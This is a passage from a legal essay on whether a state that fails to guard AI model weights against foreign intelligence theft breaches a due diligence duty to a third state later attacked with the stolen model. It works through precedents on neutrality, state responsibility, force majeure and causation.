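| *Georgia* and four others | No failure of duty | No | 5–0 |

The *Shenandoah* is the most instructive of these cases for a theft that nobody notices. It left London as the *Sea King*, apparently an ordinary merchant ship, and became a cruiser near Madeira. Under the treaty's first rule, Britain had to stop a ship only if it had "reasonable ground to believe" that the ship would be used against a friendly power, and the arbitrators unanimously found no lack of diligence up to that point. Britain became responsible for everything the ship did after leaving Melbourne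 because officials there failed to stop it from secretly recruiting crew in early 1865.

A would compare an undetected copying of the weights to the case of the *Sea King*. C would answer that A had been told how poor the companies' security was, and by one of the companies. Both points are fair. A general warning about security is more notice than Britain had about the *Sea King*, but much less than Adams gave it about particular ships.

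The award is more helpful to C on the question of A's power to act. Britain argued that its laws did not give it sufficient means to intervene, and the arbitrators rejected this excuse. By the same reasoning, A could not defend itself by saying that its legislature had never given anyone authority over the security of AI companies. The arbitrators also held that a neutral government's care must be "in exact proportion to the risks" that a belligerent would face if the neutral failed in its duties. If that applied outside neutrality, A would have to take more care to protect a model that could shut down hospitals than one that could only write advertisements.

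The $15.5 million that Britain paid was a small part of what the United States had wanted. Its "indirect" claims included higher insurance premiums, the transfer of American merchant ships to the British flag and the cost of a longer war. Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration* reports that people thought these would exceed $2 billion. The claims nearly wrecked the arbitration, which the tribunal saved by declaring, with both governments' tacit consent, that it would not consider them. In the award, the arbitrators also voted three to two against compensation for the cost of chasing the cruisers, and unanimously against compensation for prospective earnings. C should therefore not expect A to pay for C's whole national response to the attack, even if C wins its claim over the hospitals.

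### A sea fight in a neutral harbour

Portugal had a better defence in the *General Armstrong* dispute. In September 1814, when Britain and the United States were at war, this American privateer anchored at Fayal in the Azores, which belonged to neutral Portugal. A British squadron arrived the same evening. That night its boats approached the privateer, and a bloody fight followed. The next day a British ship moved in to bombard the privateer, whose captain, Samuel Reid, abandoned and destroyed it.

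Reid's protest, dated 27 September, is the first of the papers that Secretary of State Daniel Webster submitted in January 1852 in response to requests from the House of Representatives. By then the United States had been pressing the owners' claim against Portugal for decades. The two governments referred it to Louis-Napoléon, the president of France, who decided in Portugal's favour that November.

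Accounts of the award usually give two reasons. Reid turned to the Portuguese authorities only after the fighting had begun and he had himself used force in a neutral harbour. The island also had a small garrison and neglected forts, so its governor could not have stopped a British squadron.

Portugal's position was closer to A's than Albania's or Britain's was. The attackers undoubtedly belonged to a foreign state, and by fighting in the harbour they violated Portugal's rights as well as injuring the Americans. Louis-Napoléon could have rejected the claim on the ground that a neutral state has no duty to protect anyone from a foreign navy. Instead, he seems to have accepted that Portugal had such a duty but excused Portugal because of the circumstances. The case therefore modestly supports C on the principle, although the claimant lost.

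The circumstances are less favourable to A, which has large intelligence agencies and had months to prepare, whereas the governor had a handful of soldiers and one night. A could still argue that even the best security may not keep out a top-priority operation by a leading state service. Much might also depend on the company's conduct. If it hid an intrusion from the government, A could compare it to Reid, who asked for help too late. If it had asked for help beforehand and A had refused, the comparison would work against A.

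The Americans, however, were complaining about the loss of their own ship in the Portuguese harbour, where Portugal owed foreign vessels some protection. Here, the victim of the theft in A's territory is A's own company, and C is elsewhere. The award does not support a claim by a third state that suffers later from something the attackers carried away.

### "The means at its disposal"

The *Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), adopted at The Hague in 1907, sets out what neutral states owe in a naval war. Article 8 repeats much of the rule that the *Alabama* arbitrators had applied, but omits the phrase "due diligence", which had become notorious since their Geneva award. A neutral government must instead "employ the means at its disposal" to prevent anyone from fitting out or arming a ship for use against a country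 with which it is at peace.

The delegates used the same wording for acts that only a state's forces, or people with a state's authority, could commit. If a belligerent captures a ship in neutral waters and the ship is still there, Article 3 requires the neutral state to use the means at its disposal to free the ship and its crew, and to intern the captors. Article 25 requires a neutral state to watch its ports and waters as closely as its means allow, to prevent violations of the convention. Both duties concern the conduct of another state's navy, so governments had accepted by 1907 that the duty of care covers the acts of other states as well as those of private wrongdoers.

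Article 3 also requires the captor's government to release a captured ship that has already left, if the neutral state demands it. Applied to model weights, a similar rule would require A to try to interrupt any copying in progress and, if A failed, would require B to return the weights. Returning them would be of little use because B could keep a copy.

The change of wording affects how one judges a government. The Geneva arbitrators considered the danger the other side faced, whereas the Hague standard depends on the means available to the neutral state. A small country that hosts one AI company would much prefer the Hague version. The choice matters less for the United States or Britain, because they face great risks and also have ample means to guard against them.

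A's lawyers would probably rely more on Article 7, under which a neutral state need not prevent the export of arms, ammunition or anything else that could be useful to an army or fleet. A government in 1907 could therefore let a cargo of rifles leave, but Article 8 required it to stop a warship that it had reason to believe was intended for hostile operations. C would compare a frontier model to the warship, because the model can do much of the work of an attack with little help. Neither analogy is very good, since the company in A trained its model to sell to customers, and B did not get the weights through the ordinary trade that Article 7 covers.

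C could in any case use the convention only as an analogy, because it governs neutral states in a naval war. Under Article 28, it also applies only between its parties, and only if all the belligerents are parties too.

### Duties in territory that another power controls

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the neutrality cases by requiring action from a state that had lost control of part of its territory. In the early 1990s, separatists took over Transdniestria, a strip of eastern Moldova, with Russian support. They imprisoned four men and sentenced one of them, the politician Ilie Ilaşcu, to death. The four complained against both Moldova and Russia, and in *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004) the court found violations by both states.

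Moldova did not govern Transdniestria and could not itself free the men imprisoned there. The judges still held that it had to take the diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures that were in its power and consistent with international law to protect the men's rights, according to a later judgment available on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. They declined to specify the measures, but would check whether Moldova had done enough.

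Moldova had known about the prisoners for years, so the dispute was mostly about whether it had done enough to help them. The majority found it at fault only from May 2001 onwards, after the separatists had freed Ilaşcu but while others were still in prison. In a dissent reproduced by Lexploria, a judge argued that Moldova's responsibility should date from 1997, when the European Convention on Human Rights began to bind it. He thought Moldova had settled into a "rather acquiescent attitude" after the 1992 ceasefire. When the prisoners' case returned to the European Court in *Ivanţoc and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2011), the Court again found violations by Russia, but this time none by Moldova.

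Lawyers who study occupation found the 2004 judgment striking because the law had traditionally focused on the occupier's duties. *Territorial Jurisdiction and Positive Obligations of an Occupied State*, a chapter on the case, describes it as the first in which the European Court held that a state without effective control over part of its territory still had some positive obligations there. The chapter calls such a state a "victim" state. A is in a milder version of this situation, because B's theft deprives it of control over only one file. A still governs the company, its building and its staff. If Moldova had duties despite Russia's power in Transdniestria, A can hardly argue that B's power relieves it of all duties towards a company in one of its own cities.

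The reasoning might also extend to the months after the theft. Moldova had to keep pressing for the prisoners' release, and A could similarly impose sanctions on B, threaten to expel its diplomats or press it to destroy the copy. These steps may well fail, but Moldova's duty did not depend on success.

*Ilaşcu* helps C answer the objection that the wrongdoer was a powerful foreign state, but it doesn't help C show that A owed it a duty. Moldova had promised in a treaty to secure the rights of people within its jurisdiction, and the prisoners were on its own territory, even if it could not reach them. C's patients are outside A's territory.

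### The rule as cyber experts state it

Newer texts on cyberspace address foreign states more explicitly. In 2021, a UN group of government experts explained that, under the voluntary norm on the use of territory, a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to use information and communications technologies within its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts. This wording covers foreign states as well as criminals and other private hackers.

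The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, contains a similar rule. Rule 6 of the 2017 edition, which Dias and Coco quote in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing others to use its territory, or infrastructure under its governmental control, for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The rule defines the operations it covers by their effects and makes no exception for those carried out by a third state. Such an exception would be odd, because foreign intelligence services carry out many of the most serious cyber operations and often route them through other countries.

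Dias and Coco describe due diligence in equally broad terms, saying it might oblige states to do their best to address known or foreseeable harms that come from or pass through their territory, "irrespective of who or what caused them". This reading is attractive partly because investigators often can't tell who is behind a cyber operation. If the duty applied only to private hackers, a victim would first have to prove that no state was involved, which is usually no easier than proving that one was. The government of Japan, which regards the duty as binding online, sponsored their study, but this practical argument doesn't depend on Japan's support.

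Sceptical governments would object that due diligence does not bind them, but that objection applies to criminals as much as to spies, and they have not offered a separate rule for foreign states. A has a stronger argument about the word "permit". Albania permitted the minefield because it knew about it and did nothing. A did not permit B to enter the company's network, and would have removed B if it had noticed the intrusion.

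If C's intelligence service sees B getting into the company's systems before the theft, C can warn A in writing, with as much detail as it can safely give, as Adams warned the British about the ships at Liverpool. The 2021 experts counted notice given in good faith as knowledge, so A would then have trouble claiming that it did not know, and would have to explain what it did with the warning.

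## When does a successful theft show that the state failed in its duty?

Even if a court accepts that A owed C a duty of due diligence covering thefts by foreign spies, proving that B copied the weights doesn't show that A broke that duty. A may have made a proper effort to prevent the theft and failed because B was more capable.

### A duty to try and a duty to succeed

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a successful theft doesn't by itself show that A failed in its duty. C has to show what A should have done and that A didn't do it. An obligation of result, by contrast, requires a state to bring about a particular outcome. If A had promised in a treaty that nobody would steal frontier weights from its companies, any theft would break the promise, however good the security had been. A could then escape responsibility only through one of international law's few general defences.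 In its commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission (2007) says the test for any breach is to compare what the state did with what the obligation required.

In *Plattform "Ärzte für das Leben" v. Austria* (1988), an association of anti-abortion doctors complained that counter-demonstrators had disrupted its protests even though the police were there. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint. It held that a state must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations go ahead peacefully, but cannot guarantee that they will, and has wide discretion in choosing the means. A state accused of failing to prevent the theft of model weights would like a court to judge it by the same standard.

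A duty of diligence can be close to a duty of result. In *Colozza v. Italy* (1985), an Italian court had tried and sentenced a man who had no actual notice of the trial. The European Court treated his right to a fair hearing as imposing a duty of result, yet it examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective. Oyarzábal argues that once a rule establishes what diligence requires in a given setting, doing those things becomes the result that a court looks for. Parts of A's duty may therefore be easy to check, such as whether its legislature gave somebody authority over the security of weights, even if people can argue about whether A tried hard enough to stop B.

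Under Article 14 of the Articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. If A's duty is to prevent thefts, years of weak supervision do not breach it until somebody steals a model, so C has no claim without a theft. If the duty is to prevent harm to C, the breach occurs when the hospitals are attacked.

### The company's lapse and the state's own

If B got in because an engineer at the company left a password where anyone could find it, that carelessness is the private firm's act, not A's. C might be tempted to call A "indirectly" responsible for it, and governments sometimes talk this way.

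*The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) examines the statements on cyberspace that fifteen governments contributed to a UN collection in 2021. Nine expressly accepted that a state can be responsible for an omission, but they said little about how that works and mostly discussed who had launched an attack. Estonia wrote that due diligence is particularly relevant when "state responsibility cannot be established". Germany presented due diligence as going beyond the ordinary cases of attribution, and Norway recommended it for operations that a victim cannot "directly" attribute.

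Schmid and Erceiş rightly consider this confused. A state that fails to take a required measure is responsible for its own failure, because under Article 4 of the Articles a state's conduct includes what its organs fail to do as well as what they do. A can therefore be responsible even if neither the attack nor the engineer's mistake is attributed to it.

Legal scholars disagree about whether attribution should be a separate step here. Pierre d'Argent and Alexia de Vaucleroy think it is enough to identify which state owed the duty, while Samantha Besson wants to keep attribution apart from breach. Schmid and Erceiş see merit in both positions. Besson's approach has a practical advantage in C's case because it requires C to identify which part of A's government failed, and how.

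| Part of A's government | What the duty might require | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Give somebody the power to set security rules | No law, years after the danger became clear |
| Regulator | Inspect companies and order repairs | It accepted the company's assurances unchecked |
| Intelligence service | Tell the company that spies are targeting it | It watched B prepare and told nobody |
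| Cybersecurity agency | Help the company resist an intrusion | It ignored a request for help |

A government has accepted blame for this sort of failure before. In 1986, after a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel, chemicals poured into the Rhine and flowed towards Germany. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the accident. C wants much the same admission from A. However, the Commission's evidence for the Swiss statement is mainly newspaper reports. The case also involved pollution, where the duty to prevent harm is much firmer, and nobody was suggesting that a foreign government had started the fire, whereas a foreign intelligence service stole the weights.

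### An embassy that nobody defended

The *Tehran Hostages* case is the model example of a state breaching its duty by failing to act. On 4 November 1979, several hundred militants overran the American embassy in Tehran. They took about three hours to gain control, and during that time the embassy called the Iranian authorities for help. The guards outside made no apparent effort to stop the militants, and the government sent no forces in time to protect the staff. That February, the same authorities had ended another armed attack on the embassy within hours.

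In its 1980 judgment, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack on the embassy as Iran's own act, because nothing showed that the militants were then acting for the state. It held Iran responsible for its inaction. The authorities knew their obligations, knew from the embassy's calls for help that the need was urgent, and had the means to act, but completely failed to act. UNIDIR finds the same two conditions, knowledge and capacity, in *Corfu Channel*.

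Iran's leaders later endorsed the occupation of the US embassy and kept it going, which made it the state's own act from then on. State A is unlikely to adopt the company's conduct in this way. Its ministers may well defend the company in public, but a few sympathetic words after a theft fall well short of the clear and unequivocal adoption needed to make private conduct the state's own.

Iran's response to the February attack damaged its position because it proved that the authorities could protect the embassy when they wanted to. C would look for similar evidence in A's record. If A makes weapons contractors vet their staff and keep designs off the internet, it has shown that it can make a private company guard a secret from spies. A would then need to justify asking less of a company with a dangerous model.

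In other respects A's case will be less clear than Iran's. The embassy was under open attack, its staff were asking for help, and the government's whole failure happened in one morning. A's failure would probably be spread over several years and several agencies, most of which will have done something. C would have to show that what they did was not enough, which requires a closer look at what A knew, what it could do and what was reasonable.

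### What A knew or should have known

C doesn't necessarily have to prove that the state actually knew about the operation. Mikanagi (2021), in *Application of the Due Diligence Principle to Cyber Operations*, reads *Corfu Channel* as covering what a state should have known as well as what it did know. The judgment is weak support for this reading, since the Court concluded that Albania did know about the mines. But Oyarzábal expressed a similar view to that of Mikanagi, a Japanese foreign ministry official writing in a personal capacity. He told the Commission that due diligence has long included the vigilance of a good government in looking for risks, and that technical capability raises the standard of what a state should know. On that view, a country with a large signals intelligence agency can't claim ignorance as easily as a small country that hosts a data centre.

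The International Law Commission took a similar position in its articles on hazardous activities. States must make reasonable efforts to inform themselves, and they must keep looking for dangerous activities they have not yet identified. This is compatible with the UN experts' view in 2021 that governments need not monitor everything on their networks. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so A can ask each of them how it protects the weights without monitoring private communications.

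A's duty depends on how much it knows. It may know only that foreign services want frontier models, or that a particular company's defences are too weak to keep them out, or that B is already inside that company's network. If A knows only of the general threat, it has reason to make rules but not to contact the company urgently, as it would if it knew of an intrusion. A had learned of the threat and the weak defences from the security reviews, but C would need further evidence to show that A knew about B's operation.

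The date of the theft also matters, because the standard of care changes over time and the Commission expects states to keep up with technical developments. A court should therefore ask what A knew, and what a careful government would have done, before B got in. A theft in 2023, when fewer people had thought about protecting weights, would be harder to blame on A than the same theft today.

### What power A had over the company

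The second condition is capacity. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice measured a government's effort partly by its ability to influence the people doing the harm, and Mikanagi infers that a state with such influence over people committing hostile acts must use it to stop them. In the example, the people doing the harm work for B, so C has to extend the idea to A's influence over the company, which is a victim. Mikanagi does not make this extension, but it seems fair if A could change the company's weak security.

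A has many ways to influence the company. It can make security a condition of a licence or government contract, send inspectors, and give some of the company's staff security clearances so that its agencies can brief them on threats. A may argue that its existing laws do not allow all of this, but the *Alabama* arbitrators rejected that excuse from Britain because they thought a neutral state had to amend inadequate laws.

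The duty can't mean that a government must change its laws overnight. Governments need time to consult, draft and vote, and a court would have to decide when reasonable preparation had turned into delay. A's progress in other fields might help the court decide. If A's legislature passed an urgent law on something else in a month but left weight security in committee for three years, C would have a good argument that A had delayed.

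Cost is a weaker excuse than lack of time. Under the Commission's articles, the operator of a hazardous activity should pay for prevention, and the state should pay for administration and monitoring. The Commission requires some vigilance from every government but expects more from a wealthy country with developed institutions. State A may not be able to afford a private security force for each AI company, but it can require the company to hire one.

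### What was reasonable against another state's spies

Even level 5 security might not stop a leading intelligence service, so C can't argue that A should have made the theft impossible.

C's better argument is that A omitted measures that were available. The *Tallinn Manual*, as Schmid and Erceiş quote it, treats ineffective or insufficient measures as an omission when more appropriate ones were "reasonably available and practicable". A state can therefore breach its duty by having a weak rule as well as by having none. C would need to name a particular measure and show that A could have required it at the time. For example, frontier weights are large enough that an alarm on big outgoing transfers would be useful, and A might reasonably have required one even if it could not have kept B out of the network.

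Like the *Alabama* arbitrators, the International Law Commission expects more care where the danger is greater, with stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement for an "ultrahazardous" activity. The Commission had physical dangers in mind, so a court would have to extend the principle to model theft by analogy. If it did, the protection A should have required would depend partly on what the stolen model could do, and the developer's own tests would be important evidence. For example, a test showing that the model could break into hospital networks would weaken a claim that nobody had thought it dangerous.

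B's resources reduce what A could expect to achieve, so a court should forgive more than it would after a theft by criminals. But B was also the attacker that A should have expected. If a government knows its companies face foreign spies but designs its rules to stop amateurs, the spies' skill does not make its effort reasonable.

A might reply that no frontier company anywhere was adequately protected. This is some evidence that better protection was hard to achieve, but an entire industry can be careless, especially when its members are racing each other. The Commission treats accepted international standards as a reference point for judging a state's measures, but no settled standard exists yet for model weights. A court would have to rely on experts, who would probably disagree about how quickly a company could have moved from level 3 to level 4 and how much this would have slowed its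 research.

### Could A plead force majeure?

Under Article 23 of the Articles, a state can plead force majeure as a defence only if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to perform its obligation. A needs to show only one of the two, so it could argue that B's operation was irresistible even though everyone expected it.

Another state's conduct can amount to force majeure. The International Law Commission's examples include the devastation of an area by a third state's military operations. In the *Lighthouses* arbitration, Greece had requisitioned a lighthouse from a French company in 1915, and enemy action later destroyed it. The tribunal rejected France's claim for the lighthouse's restoration on grounds of force majeure. Claims commissions have also excused governments for attacks that nobody could have foreseen. In 1873, one rejected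 a claim against Britain over the St Albans raid, in which Confederate soldiers had crossed from Canada and robbed banks in Vermont. The International Law Commission cites that decision under force majeure, though it could equally be described as a finding that Britain had not been careless.

The threshold is high, however. The Commission says the state must have had no real possibility of escaping the effects of the force. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France tried to excuse its removal of two agents from the Pacific island where it had agreed to keep them. The tribunal required "absolute and material impossibility" and held that greater difficulty or expense was not enough. B's skill makes A's task harder, so it does not meet that test.

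The defence also fits poorly with a duty of due diligence, which requires A to take reasonable measures. If A took all the measures it reasonably could, it has broken no duty and needs no defence. When A falls short, B is rarely the reason, because B's skill does not prevent A from passing a law, inspecting the company or forwarding a warning.

Force majeure would matter more if A had guaranteed that the weights would stay safe. If the company had also reached level 5, and B had used a method of breaking encryption that no outside expert knew to be possible, that would come close to an irresistible force. C would still point out that A could have ordered the company to keep the weights on machines with no outside connection, or not to train the model at all. Those are drastic steps for a government to take against one of its most valuable companies, but they are not impossible.

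One of the two ways A can lose the defence of force majeure is by causing the situation, alone or together with other factors. The Commission requires a substantial role and makes allowance for a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith. If A had recommended a security product with an unknown flaw, it could probably still rely on the defence. If A had made the company install a backdoor for A's own agencies, and B found it, A would struggle to argue that its role was minor.

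A state can also lose the defence by accepting the risk. If it has undertaken to prevent a particular situation, it can't cite that situation as an excuse. A treaty promise to protect weights from foreign intelligence services would therefore prevent A from using the defence when such a service stole them. The acceptance must be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the obligation is owed, so a minister's statement to A's parliament that the country's AI companies are safe would not count as acceptance towards C.

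A superior intelligence service could still create force majeure in an unusual case. State B might disable State A's government networks for two days while copying the weights, preventing A's cybersecurity agency from sending the company a warning it had prepared. Force majeure would excuse A's failure to warn during those two days, provided A hadn't neglected its own networks. Once the networks were working again, A would have to warn whomever it could.

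### Three versions of State A

In the first version, A has no rules on weight security and no agency in charge of it. It has read the security reviews and decided to leave the matter to the companies. C has a strong case. The International Law Commission describes the standard as that of a "good Government", with a legal system and enough administration to control and monitor dangerous activities, and A has chosen not to use either to protect weights. A's best reply is that a state can take measures other than formal rules. If its intelligence agencies regularly briefed the company and helped it find intruders, A may have done more than a country with a statute that nobody enforces. Without such help, A would need to show that it had learned of the danger too recently to act.

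A second version of A requires level 3 security and checks that companies achieve it. This case is harder to judge, because level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders but not a capable state service. The European Union gives some idea of such a system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models demands extensive cybersecurity measures. They also worry that the EU relies heavily on self-regulation and that governments struggle to provide the expertise for effective oversight. C would ask A about the same weaknesses, starting with whether inspectors had ever tested the company's claims.

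A court should probably find no breach if A enforced level 3 as a first step, set dates for reaching level 4, and had its agencies help companies in the meantime. The leading companies were at about level 3 in late 2026, and A would have been pushing them further. The answer changes if A made level 3 permanent after its own advisers had said that foreign states were the main threat. A would then have knowingly chosen a standard unsuited to the most likely thief, and enforcing it well would not make up for that.

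In the third version, A had excellent rules but ignored a specific warning from an allied government that B had obtained a named employee's login details and would use them within days. The message sat unanswered in an inbox, and B took the weights that weekend. This version is closest to *Tehran Hostages*, and C should win even if A's general system was the best in the world, because A knew about the danger and could have reduced it with one phone call.

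Japan's official position partly supports C. According to the passage Mikanagi quotes, a credible notification can oblige a state to use its influence over a group it supports, if that group may be planning a seriously harmful cyber operation. The company is not such a group, but the reasoning about notice also applies here. Mikanagi also notes that it is unsettled whether a state must act on every report, however unreliable or minor. A could reasonably take a few hours to check where the message came from, but it couldn't leave the message unread. A vague message that B was "interested in AI companies" would have added little to what A already knew.

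A might argue that it kept quiet to protect the ally's source. That is a legitimate concern, and a court should take it seriously, but A could have told the company to reset every employee's login details that night without explaining why.

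## Does the thief's deliberate act break the chain of causation?

Suppose C has proved that A neglected its duty, perhaps by leaving an ally's warning unread. A can still deny that its neglect caused any hospitals to close, because B's officers chose to steal the model and B's government later chose to attack C with it. On this view, B caused the harm and A only gave it the opportunity.

Lawyers call conduct like B's an intervening act, meaning an independent act that follows the breach and supposedly breaks the link between the breach and the injury. If A is right that B's act broke this link, A owes C nothing for the hospitals.

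### A free choice as a new cause

The best-known account of this intuition is H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which examines how judges and ordinary people pick out one cause from the many conditions necessary for an event. Hart and Honoré argued that we readily trace harm back through natural events but usually stop at a person's free, deliberate and informed act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a breeze carries the flames into a forest, he has burned the forest down. But if the flames are dying and a stranger pours petrol on them, we say the stranger burned the forest down, even though there would have been no fire without the cigarette.

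The later act breaks the chain only if it is truly free. In 2008 the House of Lords held that an injured worker's suicide did not break the chain, because the accident had left him severely depressed and less able to decide for himself. C could not say the same of B, whose government knew what it was doing.

Hart and Honoré recognised an exception where someone has a duty to guard against another person's deliberate wrong. A nightwatchman who sleeps through a burglary can't use the burglar's deliberate act as a defence. Hart and Honoré thought such people were liable for providing an opportunity for harm, which they distinguished from causing it in the ordinary sense.

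In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), the English Court of Appeal held a decorator liable for a theft from a house where he had been working alone. He had gone out for two hours to buy wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took jewellery and clothes. The decorator argued that keeping burglars out was not his job. The court reasoned that the cause of the loss depends on whose liability is in question. The unlocked door would not count as the cause at the thief's trial, but the decorator's negligence was the cause in the claim against him, because he had a duty to take reasonable care against thieves. Lord Justice Tucker, quoted in a later Canadian judgment that the legal research company Alexi reproduces, said the decorator was negligent in failing to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened".

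The same court reached the opposite result in *Lamb v Camden London Borough Council* (1981). The council's workmen had burst a water main, the ground under a house subsided, and the tenant had to leave. Squatters moved into the empty house and did about £30,000 worth of damage. The council admitted liability for nuisance, but the court held that the squatters' damage was too remote and that the likelihood of squatters coming did not by itself settle the question. The judges' reasons differed, but the result is easy to understand because the council's duty was to avoid damaging the houses beside its trench, and nobody had entrusted it with keeping trespassers out of them.

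A later appeal, reported in the Estates Gazette, had a similar outcome to the decorator's case. Rubypoint, a company, breached a contract, and a burglary followed. The company had to pay because the burglary was reasonably foreseeable when the parties made the contract and the breach was a substantial cause of the loss.

If A owed C a duty to protect the weights from foreign spies, A's position resembles the decorator's. But the decorator's thief only kept the jewellery. If he had also taken a kitchen knife and stabbed someone in the next street a month later, few judges would have held the decorator liable for the stabbing. B also made two free choices, first to steal and then to attack, and a duty to guard against the theft doesn't automatically cover the attack.

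### Borrowing from national law

English decisions would not bind an international court, but it might well consult them. Paparinskis (2024), in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, notes that the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has used scholarship on domestic tort law when stating the international rules on compensation. His paper was the proposal for a new International Law Commission project on the subject.

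Some scholars distrust borrowing ideas about causation from national law. In *Causation in International Law* (2022), Alexander Orakhelashvili sets out to work from the international legal system itself and criticises several borrowed ideas, including concurrent causation. Their use in national courts does not make them rules between states. But C's argument from *Stansbie* needs to borrow very little, because it depends mostly on the purpose of the broken duty, and the Commission's commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility also allows that purpose to be considered.

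### What the injury must have to do with the breach

Article 31 obliges a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury "caused by" its wrongful act. According to the commentary, the breach must have been a cause in fact, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without it. The injury must also not be too remote, because the consequences of an event can continue indefinitely. Tribunals have variously asked whether an injury was direct, foreseeable or proximate. The Commission mentions two other possible considerations, which are whether state organs caused the harm deliberately and whether the harm fell within the scope of the broken rule, given that rule's purpose. It declined to adopt a single test and accepted that the necessary link may vary from one obligation to another.

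The point about deliberate harm helps A somewhat. Arangio-Ruiz's *Second Report on State Responsibility* (1989) recounts that the arbitrators in the *Dix* case held governments responsible only for the "proximate and natural consequences" of their acts and refused compensation for remote ones unless there was evidence of a deliberate intention to injure. A was careless at worst, so a court might stop tracing the consequences of A's breach sooner than it would with B's.

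The purpose of the rule is more useful to C. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a shipowner had failed to put sheep in the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the sheep's owner lost his case because Parliament had required pens to stop disease from spreading, not to keep animals from drowning.

Suppose C relied on a treaty that required A to protect trade secrets. The theft would be what the treaty was meant to prevent, but the hospitals would be in the position of the sheep, because the treaty's purpose was to protect businesses from unfair competition. C's claim is different if A owes other states a duty of due diligence. C doesn't own the weights and loses nothing when somebody copies them, so the only apparent reason for A to owe C a duty to guard them is to protect C from what a thief might do with them. On this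 reasoning, once C has established the duty, B's attack is the kind of event it was supposed to prevent.

That is C's best answer to the objection about two free choices, and it distinguishes A from the decorator in the case where the thief took a knife. The decorator's duty protected the householder's belongings, while A's would protect the people against whom the stolen weapon might be used. A is more like a gun shop that left its door open, if the law required gun shops to lock up for public safety.

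A could reply that C has defined the duty's purpose too broadly. A court might, for instance, derive the duty from the precautionary principle and the danger of human extinction, as Druzin and colleagues propose. A temporary hospital shutdown would then fall well outside the harm that justified the duty. C therefore has reason to choose carefully which duty it invokes at the start of its case, since a duty meant to prevent catastrophe may be easier to defend in principle but cover less of C's loss.

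### Steps that the wrongdoer could foresee

Arbitrators have had to decide several times whether a state must pay for an injury when other people's acts came between its breach and the harm. Arangio-Ruiz, then the International Law Commission's Special Rapporteur on state responsibility, collected many of these awards and found that arbitrators had largely given up the old distinction between "direct" and "indirect" damage, partly because tribunals had tended to call damage "indirect" when they had decided not to compensate it.

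The commission that settled American claims against Germany after the First World War used a different test. The chain could have any number of links, provided none was broken and the claimant could trace the loss "clearly, unmistakably, and definitely" back to Germany's act. It also refused to follow a "tangled network" of causes and effects to connect Germany with a distant loss. C would have to trace each step from A's failure through the break-in, the copying and the preparation of the attack to the closure of the hospitals. The hardest part might be proving that B attacked with the stolen copy rather than another model.

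The *Portuguese Colonies* award of 1928 is more specific than this test about what breaks a chain of causation. German troops had attacked Portuguese posts in Angola in 1914, and the local population then revolted against Portuguese rule. Germany had not organised the revolt, and the rebels decided for themselves to fight. The arbitrators nevertheless held Germany liable for the damage it could have predicted from the revolt. They thought it unfair to make a victim bear losses that the original wrongdoer had foreseen, and perhaps even wanted, merely because there were intermediate links in the chain. But they excluded losses connected to the wrong only by an unforeseen series of exceptional circumstances, involving outside causes that the wrongdoer could not have predicted.

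This award is probably C's best authority against a rule that any free human choice breaks the chain. C would say that the theft and the attack are foreseeable links in it. A model that can break into computer networks is useful to attackers, and in 2025 Anthropic had already caught a group it believed to be state-sponsored trying to use Claude for that purpose. A would answer that invading a colony, as Germany did, is rather different from regulating a company badly, and that the words "perhaps even wanted" cannot apply to A.

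The *Samoan Claims* dispute, which Germany brought against Britain and the United States, produced a similar test. The wrongdoer was liable for damage that a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen as likely, but only if its action in fact caused the damage and the damage "cannot be attributed to any other causes". A would rely on the last condition, because the hospital closures can be attributed to B. Taken literally, though, that condition would defeat almost every claim against a state for failing to prevent somebody else's wrong, including Britain's successful claim against Albania. A court would be more likely to keep the foreseeability requirement than this condition.

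The Italian jurist Gabriele Salvioli, whom Arangio-Ruiz quotes, accepted that an outside event can interrupt causation but warned tribunals to apply that principle with judgement. He thought the link was not broken if the breach helped to bring about the outside event or exposed the victim to its effects, and that the wrongdoer then had to compensate the resulting injury. A's neglect would fit this description if it made B's theft easier. By the time B attacks, that neglect has also exposed C to a greater danger than C would have faced if A had done its duty.

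### Two causes and one injury

Whether B's act affects how much A owes is a separate question from whether it breaks the causal link between A and the injury. The commentary to Article 31 treats such cases as a combination of two causes. The Commission says international practice does not support reducing reparation because of a concurrent cause, unless the victim was also at fault. Its examples are *Tehran Hostages*, where the militants' acts combined with official inaction, and *Corfu Channel*. It adds that the case for full reparation is even stronger when the other wrongdoers are private individuals.

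A state may pay less if part of the injury can be separated from its breach. Suppose ten hospitals are out of action after B's attack, but B's officers had disabled the computers at three of them a week earlier without using the stolen model. A's breach did not contribute to the loss at those three. If the other seven closed because of an attack that used the model, A can't reduce what it owes for them just because B also contributed to the loss.

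In the *Zafiro* arbitration of 1925, the tribunal put the burden of separating the losses on the responsible state. The crew of an American supply ship and local insurgents had both looted British-owned property in the Philippines in 1898, and nobody could tell who had taken what. Because the crew had played a substantial part, the tribunal made the United States pay for all the losses. It refused interest, however, because it was sure that the crew had not caused a considerable part of the damage.

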